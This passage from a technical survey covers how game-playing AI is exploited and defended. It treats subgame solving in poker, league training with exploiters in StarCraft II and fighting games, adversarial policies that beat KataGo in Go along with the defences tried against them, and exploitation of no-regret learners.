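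Čermák and colleagues tested whether refined strategies win more against opponents who make mistakes. The opponents included partly trained programs and a model of human play in which bigger mistakes are rarer. The best equilibrium strategy against each opponent did significantly better than the worst, and refined strategies typically came close to the best. The simplest refinement did almost as well as the most complicated. Among the strategies that guarantee the game value, it picks the one that wins the most against a random opponent. In the In and Out game, this is enough to select A. Farina and Sandholm likewise found that their one-sided version tended to do better than an ordinary equilibrium strategy against imperfect opponents.

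### Solving the game again during play

Another remedy is to wait until a situation arises and then solve the rest of the game again in more detail. This is called *subgame solving*, and it improves on a precomputed strategy called the *blueprint*. An agent whose blueprint chooses B could work out that A is better once In has been played.

Hidden information makes this harder, because the agent doesn't know how the opponent reached the situation. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses the example of a coin toss that only the opponent sees. The opponent can either sell the coin, gaining 0.50 if it landed heads and losing 0.50 if it landed tails, or make the agent guess how it landed. The agent wins 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong guess or for forfeiting. In the blueprint, the agent sometimes forfeits, and the opponent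 is predicted to ask for a guess 75% of the time with heads and 50% of the time with tails.

| Method | Agent's response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the blueprint | Heads 50%, tails 25%, forfeit 25% | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | Always heads | 0.75 |
| Resolving | Several solutions, including the blueprint | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Maxmargin | Heads 62.5%, tails 37.5% | 0.375 |
| Best possible | Heads 25%, tails 75% | 0 |

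*Unsafe solving* assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. Heads then looks more likely, so the agent always guesses heads, and the opponent can respond by selling every head and asking for a guess with every tail. *Resolving* instead lets a simulated opponent either enter the subgame or leave with what it could have won against the blueprint. The new strategy only has to make entering no better than leaving, which guarantees that exploitability doesn't rise. *Maxmargin* goes further. It calculates how much less the opponent can win by entering than the blueprint allowed, once for heads and once for tails, and makes the smaller of the two reductions as large as possible.

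Brown and Sandholm compared these methods in a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. With a crude card abstraction, unsafe solving lowered exploitability from 284 to 66 mbb/g, while maxmargin lowered it only to 135. But with a much finer abstraction, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while maxmargin lowered it to about 20.

The gains were largest for bets outside the blueprint, which neither player could make during training. In another test, the opponent could bet three-quarters of the pot, but the agent's blueprint didn't include that bet. Translating it into a size in the blueprint left the agent exploitable for 1,465 mbb/g. The best method for solving a new subgame after each such bet lowered this to 119 mbb/g.

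Libratus used this technique from the third betting round onward. It beat professionals in 2017 by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands, although the match didn't measure how much subgame solving contributed. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Libratus relied on a precomputed table in the first half of the game because each subgame extended to the end of the hand, and solving it that early would have taken too much computation.

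Resolving can also reproduce the original problem. Suppose the blueprint chooses B after In. The simulated opponent can leave and lose 1, or enter and lose 1 against B or 2 against A. Entering is no better than leaving against either choice, so resolving can still return B. Maxmargin would choose A because the opponent loses more by entering against A.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that the simulated opponent may never enter the subgame from positions that are common in the real game, where the opponent has no option to leave. They combined the two remedies by forcing the simulated opponent to enter with a small probability, based on how the blueprint expected it to play. In tests on Leduc hold'em and two other games, refined solutions reduced exploitability by more than 50% in some cases. With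 forced entry, resolving did about as well as unsafe solving while keeping its guarantee. CFR needed more iterations to converge, but stopping early gave results no worse than resolving without forced entry.

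## What do leagues of exploiters achieve in games too large to solve?

Video games such as StarCraft II are too large for CFR or an exact best-response calculation, so developers train neural networks to play them. The simplest opponent for a network is a copy of itself. Training this way can produce a strong player, but it can also cycle through the same strategies. *League training* keeps old opponents and adds exploiters, which are agents trained only to find weaknesses. One league produced a program that ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft II players. But in a fighting game, a newly trained exploiter won 94% of its games against an agent from a smaller league.

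### Why self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts by always throwing rock, then repeatedly switches to the best response to its own latest strategy. It moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The player seems to keep improving because each version beats the one before, yet every version loses every game to the right reply. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the same problem in StarCraft, where many strategies beat each other in a cycle.

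CFR avoids this because its regret totals include every strategy the opponent has used so far, and because it outputs an average of its past strategies. A network that trains only against its latest version keeps no such record and can lose the ability to beat earlier versions.

### Adding one best response at a time

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, computes each new strategy as a best response to the average of all earlier ones. The table compares it with self-play in rock-paper-scissors. When two throws do equally well, fictitious play here picks the one that beats its latest throw.

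| Round | Self-play's latest throw | Fictitious play's new throw | Fictitious play's average (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.33 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 17%, 33%, 50% | 0.17 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 44%, 22%, 33% | 0.11 |

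The latest throw has an exploitability of 1 in every round under both self-play and fictitious play, but the exploitability of the average of fictitious play's throws goes to zero. To play the average, a program has to keep all the earlier strategies and pick one at random before each game.

*Double oracle*, from 2003, gives the earlier strategies unequal weights. It treats the choice among them as a small game, calculates an equilibrium of that game, and adds a best response to the equilibrium. If the only earlier strategy is rock, the best response is paper. With rock and paper, the equilibrium is to throw paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is an even mixture, which no throw can beat.

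In a rock-paper-scissors population with no scissors player, always throwing paper looks unexploitable because no one in the population can beat it. Similarly, an agent in a league of trained agents can look unexploitable if none of the others has found the strategy that beats it.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), from 2017, applies double oracle to games where nobody can calculate a best response. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, used it in simulated football:

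1. Start with a few agents, let them play each other, and record the results in a table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium for the game of choosing one agent from the table.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new agent against opponents drawn from that equilibrium.
4. Add the new agent, play it against the others to extend the table, and return to step 2.

Training each new agent from scratch is slow because each one has to relearn how to dribble toward the goal. Song and colleagues instead started each new agent from the previous round's agent. This saved time but tended to produce agents with similar styles, so the researchers varied the rewards to make the agents play differently.

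Fictitious play and double oracle can need many rounds, and with neural networks each round means training an agent to convergence. In the five games where Rudolph and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly, PSRO mostly did poorly, and neural fictitious play usually did worse than policy-gradient methods trained in ordinary self-play. In direct matches, PSRO lost to those methods by between 0.27 and 0.49 points per game. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious play, and stopped every run after 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. The results still suggest that self-play with a large enough bonus for unpredictability doesn't need a population to avoid cycling through the same strategies, at least in games of this size.

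### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, each player builds a base and an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Players see enemy units only when their own units are close enough. AlphaStar, which DeepMind announced in 2019, chooses among about 10^26 actions at each step, over thousands of steps. It would be very unlikely to find a good plan by chance, so DeepMind first trained it to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games.

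Twelve copies of the resulting network then trained in a league. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that having every agent play to win wasn't enough, and that some had to focus on exposing the others' flaws. Nine of the twelve were therefore exploiters. The other three were the main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, and were meant to play humans.

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
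|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past players that the agent struggles to beat (15%) | Current main agents, or earlier versions when the exploiter wins less than 20% of its games | All past players |
| When the league saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After the exploiter beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After the exploiter beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
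| Return to the network that imitates humans | Never | After every saved copy | After a quarter of saved copies |

A saved copy never changes, but it stays in the league as an opponent. The resets let an exploiter find a different weakness. An exploiter needs only one plan that works against its target, so it doesn't have to be a good all-round player.

The league usually chooses past opponents according to how hard they are to beat. If an agent beats a past player with probability x, it meets that player with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, so a higher p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose a league has 100 past players. The agent beats 99 of them 95% of the time but always loses to the last, an exploiter. If it met all of them equally often, only 1% of these games would be against the exploiter, and the agent could almost ignore it. With p = 2, about 80% of the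 games would be against the exploiter.

DeepMind trained each of the twelve agents on 32 specialized processors for 44 days, and the league accumulated almost 900 players.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the league in a simplified setting with one map and one race. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A player rated 1824 should beat one rated 1540 about 84% of the time. The researchers also scored each whole league on how hard it was to exploit. The score rose from 6% without exploiters to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds.

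A second experiment left out the exploiters and varied how often main agents met past versions of themselves.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally often | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

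Self-play alone produced a strong agent that still lost more often than it won against some earlier version of itself. Playing only past versions prevented most of this forgetting but slowed learning, because the agent spent many games on opponents it already beat. Mixing self-play with games against past versions let the agent learn faster while still preventing most of the forgetting.

The human recordings mattered even more than the choice of opponents. Without them, an agent reached a rating of only 149. The exploiters also depended on them, since each new exploiter started from the network that imitated humans, and training penalized all agents for departing too far from it. This probably made the exploiters good at finding weaknesses to human-like strategies, but less likely to find weaknesses to strange ones.

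Against people, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier, with all three races. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it and come back with a plan. DeepMind ended one round of games early when an account's anonymity was compromised. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches didn't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

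Other evidence suggested that AlphaStar's main agents were becoming more robust. The main exploiters did worse against them as training went on, and the main agents did better against a separate set of agents trained to follow particular human strategies. But the exploiters had limited time before each reset, and the separate agents weren't trained to find AlphaStar's weaknesses.

### Testing with a new exploiter

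A more demanding test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new exploiter against it. The exploiter's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues built such an exploiter by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Like local best response, it has access to the agent's strategy.

They checked the method in games where they knew the exact answer. Against a reinforcement-learning agent in Leduc hold'em, the exploiter found 93% of the true exploitability. Against a player who always calls in a simplified no-limit hold'em, it found only 69%. The method is also far slower than an exact calculation where one is possible. In Leduc, calculating a best response takes 30 microseconds, while learning one takes 150 seconds.

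A failed attack is hard to interpret. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an early version of a program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game player, but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it failed against these stronger versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the same method found a way to win no matter how long the program searched before each move, although the exploit took longer to find when the program searched more.

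*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to league training in Street Fighter II, a two-player fighting game. The agents see the screen and choose moves such as kicks, punches and jumps. Each method produced separate agents for the left and right sides of the screen. For each side, Li and colleagues froze the highest-rated agent and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

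| Training method | Elo rating (left, right) | New exploiter's win rate (against left, against right) |
|---|---|---|
| Only against the game's built-in opponent | not reported | 99%, 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 1082, 1164 | 96%, 91% |
| Fictitious play | 1079, 1150 | 100%, 95% |
| PSRO | 1262, 1517 | 97%, 88% |
| League | 1682, 1503 | 94%, 94% |

An unexploitable agent would lose no more than half its games. The league's left-side agent was rated 600 points higher than the one trained against a single learning partner, but the exploiter's win rate against it was only 2 percentage points lower. On the right side, league training did slightly worse than training against a single partner. These small differences could be noise, since each figure is an average over only three runs.

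At one stage in training, the league's main agent on the left had a high win rate against every player on the right except the current main agent. It had therefore learned to beat the exploiters it had trained against, but was still not hard for a new one to beat. Some people also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

The fighting-game experiment shows that a large gain in rating can leave exploitability almost unchanged. It doesn't show that AlphaStar was as easy to exploit, because the fighting-game league had no human recordings and its main agents trained for about 650 million steps, fewer than AlphaStar's main agents took between one saved copy and the next.

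### How many exploiters, and how different?

Earlier work had shown that an agent trained against one exploiter becomes robust to that exploiter but remains vulnerable to a new one. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training against more opponents would reduce this vulnerability. They trained agents against populations of different sizes, then attacked each agent with exploiters it had not trained against.

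One of their games was Laser Tag, where two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. An exploiter needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating an agent that had trained in self-play for 25 million. Training the agent against more opponents generally slowed the attack, but each increase helped less. With 80 opponents, a successful attack took almost twice as many training steps, but training the agent took about 80 times as much computation. Exploiters that kept training still beat it on average.

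In their other game, Simple Push, one player has to stay near a target whose location only the opponent knows. Training against two opponents gave significantly more protection than self-play, and training against up to 16 added little. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a handful of broad strategies, so a small population covers them. If so, the number of exploiters an agent needs may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on its size.

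In Simple Push, the attack didn't work until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game or the score. With 50 possible messages, exploiters learned to use them to confuse the agent they were attacking, but with fewer than 25, they failed. An agent can therefore become exploitable through information it has no reason to use.

Varying the exploiters can also make a league of the same size more effective. AlphaStar's main exploiters all have the same general aim, to beat the main agents. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave each exploiter its own goal, and report that this made the exploiters much better at spotting weaknesses in the main agent and the whole league.

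### Making exploiters cheaper

Few researchers have the computing power for a league of AlphaStar's size. *TStarBot-X* (2020), another StarCraft program, was an attempt at the same design with one main agent and four exploiters. It generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, instead made each exploiter learn faster by letting it use the main agent's own judgment. A network that plays games often estimates how much it expects to win from each position. An ordinary exploiter learns only from the final result. The Minimax Exploiter also receives a small signal after every move:

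reward = r − αγ max_a Q(s′, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the main agent's next position, and max_a Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of what it will win with its best move there. γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight, and α sets the strength of the signal. With α = 0.01, an estimate of 5 points reduces the exploiter's reward by about 0.05. The exploiter therefore learns to steer toward positions where the main agent's estimate is low.

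Bairamian and colleagues tested Minimax Exploiters in For Honor, a sword-fighting game, running the matches on a single machine. A main exploiter joined the league once it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league gained 16 Minimax Exploiters, compared with 13 ordinary ones. In a separate comparison of four leagues, each with a different type of exploiter, the main agent trained against Minimax Exploiters beat the other three main agents in 66% to 80% of duels. This shows that it was stronger than they were but doesn't establish how exploitable it was, because those opponents weren't new exploiters.

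The method can fail if the main agent's estimates are poor. In a Connect 4 test, the opponent looked only three moves ahead, and an exploiter that relied entirely on its estimates scored about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. An exploiter that gave the estimates a small weight alongside the real result learned faster than an ordinary one. Even with a small weight, the exploiter might miss some weaknesses. If an agent wrongly rates a losing position as a winning one, the exploiter will learn from its estimates to avoid that position.

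### Adding deliberately flawed opponents

A league can also train an agent to exploit others. *AlphaExploitem*, the 2026 poker program that adapts to its opponent's earlier hands, trained against a mixture of three groups:

- **A league of strong past versions.** The current agent replaces the lowest-rated member whenever it has a higher rating.
- **Older versions of the agent.** These stay available even if they play badly, so the agent keeps meeting a variety of mistakes.
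- **Opponents with faults that the researchers designed.** In Leduc hold'em, one of the eight raises 95% of the time, and another folds almost whenever it can.

In Leduc poker, the finished agent won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the designed opponents and 1.16 from twelve flawed opponents it had never played. A version trained only in the league won about 0.5 from the designed opponents. When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the finished agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52 respectively, so about half came from adapting to the opponent. In Kuhn poker, the finished agent won 0.38 from the designed opponents but only 0.10 from new ones.

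The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, but that is weak evidence of safety, because such a strategy isn't designed to exploit mistakes. Adapting also lets an exploiter play badly for a while and then take advantage of the agent's adjustment. The nearest test used a Kuhn opponent that switched every 50 hands between betting aggressively and always folding, but the switches didn't depend on what the agent had learned.

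## Why do superhuman Go programs stay beatable after training against exploiters?

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays at a superhuman level, but in 2022 researchers trained an exploiter that beat it in 97% of games. The exploiter was otherwise weak enough to lose to amateurs. KataGo's developer and the researchers then tried to remove the weakness by training the program against such attacks. The defended versions beat the exploiters they had trained against, but new exploiters still beat them, mostly with variations of the same attack.

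### An exploiter that loses to amateurs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

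In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters against frozen copies of KataGo. An exploiter could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. It began by playing at random against early versions of KataGo that didn't search, and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

The first exploiter used a loophole in the scoring. When KataGo played without search, the exploiter could get it to pass too early, then end the game ahead on points by passing as well. Training this exploiter took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, and the exploiter then lost all 1,000 test games.

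They trained a second exploiter against the program with this rule. It learned a *cyclic attack*:

1. The exploiter places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring.
2. The exploiter surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.
4. The exploiter captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

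KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The exploiter won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to beat any opponent.

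The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. Rock-paper-scissors has a similar cycle, and a player there can avoid being exploited only by randomizing. In Go, both players see the whole board, so some strategy guarantees the best possible result without randomizing. KataGo is therefore exploitable because it makes mistakes, not because it is predictable.

### Training on positions from the attack

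In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The program learned to beat the original exploiter every time. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that retraining the exploiter against the defended program raised the exploiter's win rate from 0% to 92%.

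The win rate depends on how much the program searches. The table shows results from both papers with 4,096 visits.

| KataGo version | Exploiter | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained against this version | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained against versions up to this one | 65% |
| May 2024 | The one that won 65% against the December version | 3% |
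| May 2024 | Retrained against this version | 75% |

That exploiter's win rate fell from 65% to 3% after Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training in February 2024. The next exploiter used a larger ring of stones and won 56% of games even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so the exploiter can rescue a group that had looked dead. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched more. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the repetition rule forbids, so the information needed to avoid the mistake was available. After Wu added positions from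 this attack too, the exploiter lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 version.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the program and training the exploiter, starting from the June 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic exploiter. Each round had two steps:

1. **Defence.** The program played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. Training stopped when its win rate against the exploiter levelled off.
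2. **Attack.** The exploiter trained only against the newly defended program, which searched more as the exploiter improved. Training stopped when the exploiter won most games at a chosen level of search, or when it had used up its computing budget.

The program learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the exploiter, so the exploiter games made up about 10% of its training data. In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20% often made the program much weaker at ordinary Go, while a share of 5% or less made it learn the defence more slowly.

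In each round, the program soon won over 95% of games against the latest exploiter when it used 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier exploiters, probably because games from every previous round stayed in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though the exploiters were weak players. The defence also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final program.

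The exploiter from the ninth round, which the program never trained against, won 59% of games against the program at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new exploiter that had not taken part in the earlier rounds, with less than 5% of the computation that went into training the program. It won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another new exploiter's win rate fell from 91% to 5% when the program searched more. The nine rounds therefore protected the program against these two attacks when it searched enough, but not against the ninth-round exploiter.

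### A different kind of network

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and needs many layers to cover the whole board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* also suspected convolutions, and compared fixing one attack at a time to "squeezing a balloon".

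Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate it is superhuman with 65,536 visits. At that visit count, a retrained exploiter beat it 78% of the time with a cyclic attack. The original exploiter, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program with 512 visits.

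The type of network may still affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, 2025) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. It more than halved the error in recognizing circular patterns and raised accuracy on ladders, another pattern that stretches across the board, from 59% to 80%. Tseng and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as finding the mixed network more robust than a convolutional one but still vulnerable.

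### What it costs to find an attack

Exploitability doesn't reflect how hard a weakness is to find, so Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by the least computation needed to train an exploiter that wins a given share of games. The exploiter can't use more computation per move than the program it attacks. Researchers can establish only an upper limit on this minimum, because they may have missed an attack that needs less training. For a 50% win rate, the minimum is at most the computation needed to train the program itself, since an identical program would win half the games.

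The table gives costs in days of work for one V100 graphics processor, including any earlier exploiter that the new one started from.

| Program attacked | Exploiter's cost (GPU-days) | Share of the program's cost | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| After nine rounds, ninth-round exploiter | 7,337 | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits |
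| After nine rounds, new exploiter | 1,401 | 5% | 81% at 512 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2,632 | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The percentages can be misleading because they depend on how much compute went into training each program. Between June 2022 and May 2024, the compute used to train a successful exploiter rose by about two-thirds, but it fell slightly as a percentage of KataGo's own training compute, which had almost doubled. The transformer's 467% is high mostly because that program was trained so briefly. The 5% compares the new exploiter with all the compute used to train the program, most of which went into the original KataGo. The nine rounds had added about 6,600 GPU-days, including the compute for the exploiters, so the new exploiter took about a fifth as much compute as the defence.

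Attackers can also build on earlier exploiters. Starting from the May 2023 exploiter, Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 more GPU-days of training to beat the May 2024 version of KataGo. Defending against a known attack took even less compute, at 8 to 85 GPU-days per round, compared with 238 to 1,195 for training the exploiter. A developer who sees each new attack can therefore respond with less compute than the attacker used, but a program that is no longer updated can't adapt to new attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating programs while they are in use.

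More search made every attack less successful, but the defended programs needed more extra search to beat the strongest exploiters than to beat copies of themselves. Some attacks also became harder for people to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of them against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but beat the same version at 4,096 visits on the third attempt using the larger ring.

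### Why training on examples wasn't enough

The cyclic attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person can use the same defence against all of them, capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues report that amateurs can do this almost without fail, but the defended programs, after learning to stop one variation, didn't reliably stop others.

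The researchers built an 11 × 11 position in which Black was winning, but the transformer program, with 512 visits, gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone so that the ring was no longer complete, the program correctly put White's chance at about 2%.

The defended programs learned more than a list of positions. The program trained over the nine rounds lost only 5% of games to an unfamiliar exploiter that had trained against the December 2023 version of KataGo. But the ninth-round exploiter won 36% of games against that KataGo version with 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. Each defence worked against some variations that were absent from its training and failed against others, so an exploiter can still win by finding one that works.

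Tseng and colleagues think the weakness probably comes from self-play. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring, few games depend on defending one, so misjudging rings rarely makes the program lose. The transformer result supports this explanation, because that program was trained with the same method as KataGo but used a different type of network. Its weakness also appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading as the program improved.

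But self-play is a better explanation for how the blind spot arose than for why it survived. In the nine-round experiment, the program played almost a fifth of its games against an opponent that relied on rings, so it had plenty of examples. These examples may have been too similar, because each exploiter started from the previous one and settled on a single version of the attack. The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight also did poorly once the program used 16 or more visits, so the defences that followed were trained against weak attacks.

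Another possibility is that neural networks need far more varied examples than people do to learn a general rule, whatever the training method. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because every program learned mainly through self-play and none faced a large variety of exploiters. Defending against each fixed attack took little computation, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is producing those attacks, since training the exploiters took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. League training could provide more variety, but the researchers didn't test it.

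The rule against early passing worked better because it ruled out the mistake in every position, without relying on learning from examples. It didn't require anyone to define each dangerous kind of pass, whereas a rule against losing rings would need to identify when a ring is in danger.

### Why exact poker solvers avoid this problem

Because CFR learns separately at every information set, the program doesn't have to generalize from old situations to new ones. If an unusual line of play could beat Cepheus, the limit hold'em program, a complete best-response calculation would find it. Its tiny exploitability therefore limits how much any opponent can win from it on average, including opponents that play terribly against everyone else.

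Wang and colleagues put the number of possible Go positions at about 10^172, far too many for such a calculation. KataGo and its exploiters train on only a tiny sample of these positions and have to generalize to the rest, so either can miss a weakness.

Poker programs that relied on abstraction, such as Slumbot, similarly did well in competitions but lost heavily to a simple exploiter. Checking every possible reply protects a program from exploiters, but this was feasible in limit hold'em and not in full no-limit hold'em or Go.

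### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to later versions. The KataGo project announced stronger networks on its training page in March and April 2026. It has also released transformer-based networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. These are improvements in ordinary play, and the earlier experiments showed that a stronger program can still lose to a new exploiter.

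There are signs that the weakness remains. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as one area where Go programs still struggle. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described chaotic moves that draw the program along until it loses, even when it has a nine-stone head start. He may have been referring to the 2022 attack, since Pelrine had already won against a program with that head start and the article doesn't describe a new test.

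In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. He won by playing Go well, unlike the exploiters, which beat KataGo without a head start but would have lost to an amateur. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

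## Can a learner without regret still be exploited by a trading partner?

In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret protects a player because every point the opponent wins is a point the player loses. A trading partner's gains aren't tied to the learner's regret in this way. A seller who knows how a buyer learns can take nearly everything the purchases are worth to the buyer and still leave the buyer with no regret. Keeping *swap regret*, a stricter measure, low prevents this kind of exploitation in simple games, but games with several moves or private information require an even stricter measure.

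### What goes wrong with a third player

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoffs, and a player can use a strategy from any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. Neither is true for the couple choosing between boxing and ballet. Going to either event together is an equilibrium, but if each follows the equilibrium they prefer, they spend the evening apart and get nothing.

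The guarantee no longer holds with three players, even when the winnings add up to zero. Consider a game in which three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them 1 point. If all three toss fair coins, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But if two of them agree to always choose heads, the third player's coin differs half the time, and they lose an average of 1 point per round. They could avoid this loss by switching to heads too. If the other two instead share a secret random sequence of heads and tails, the third player loses an average of 1 point per round whatever they choose.

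CFR still has some guarantees in such games. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) proved that under certain conditions CFR stops using strictly dominated actions, meaning those that some alternative beats whatever the opponents do. It also stops using actions that become dominated once those are removed. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the jack and folding the king to a bet are both dominated. Once the second player does neither, the first player should never bet the queen, because only a king will call. One condition is that the opponents keep reaching the situation often enough for CFR to learn from it.

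Outside two-player zero-sum games, CFR loses its limit on exploitability. It still avoids dominated actions, which no belief about the opponents could justify, so it keeps a weak form of coherence.

Even this result doesn't fully carry over to the average strategy. Suppose A earns 4 against a and 0 against b, B earns 0 against a and 4 against b, and C earns 3 against either. The other player's payoff is always zero. If the players alternate between A with a and B with b, the first player earns 4 every round and has no regret about C. But the average strategy is to toss a coin between A and B, which earns 2 on average against either move, less than C would.

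Gibson therefore suggests using CFR's latest strategy when there are more than two players, which also halves the memory needed. A three-player limit hold'em program he built with CFR won its events at the 2012 computer poker competition.

The best-known program of this kind is Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. It won over 30 mbb/g on average. Its base strategy came from eight days of self-play, which would cost about $144 at market rates for computing. No theorem limits how much Pluribus could lose. Poker's rules forbid players from teaming up, so its matches didn't test the kind of attack that works in the heads-or-tails game.

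### Giving the item away first

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer who is learning how to bid. The buyer's method is *mean-based*, meaning the buyer rarely chooses an option whose total payoff so far is well below the best option's. Many standard no-regret methods are mean-based.

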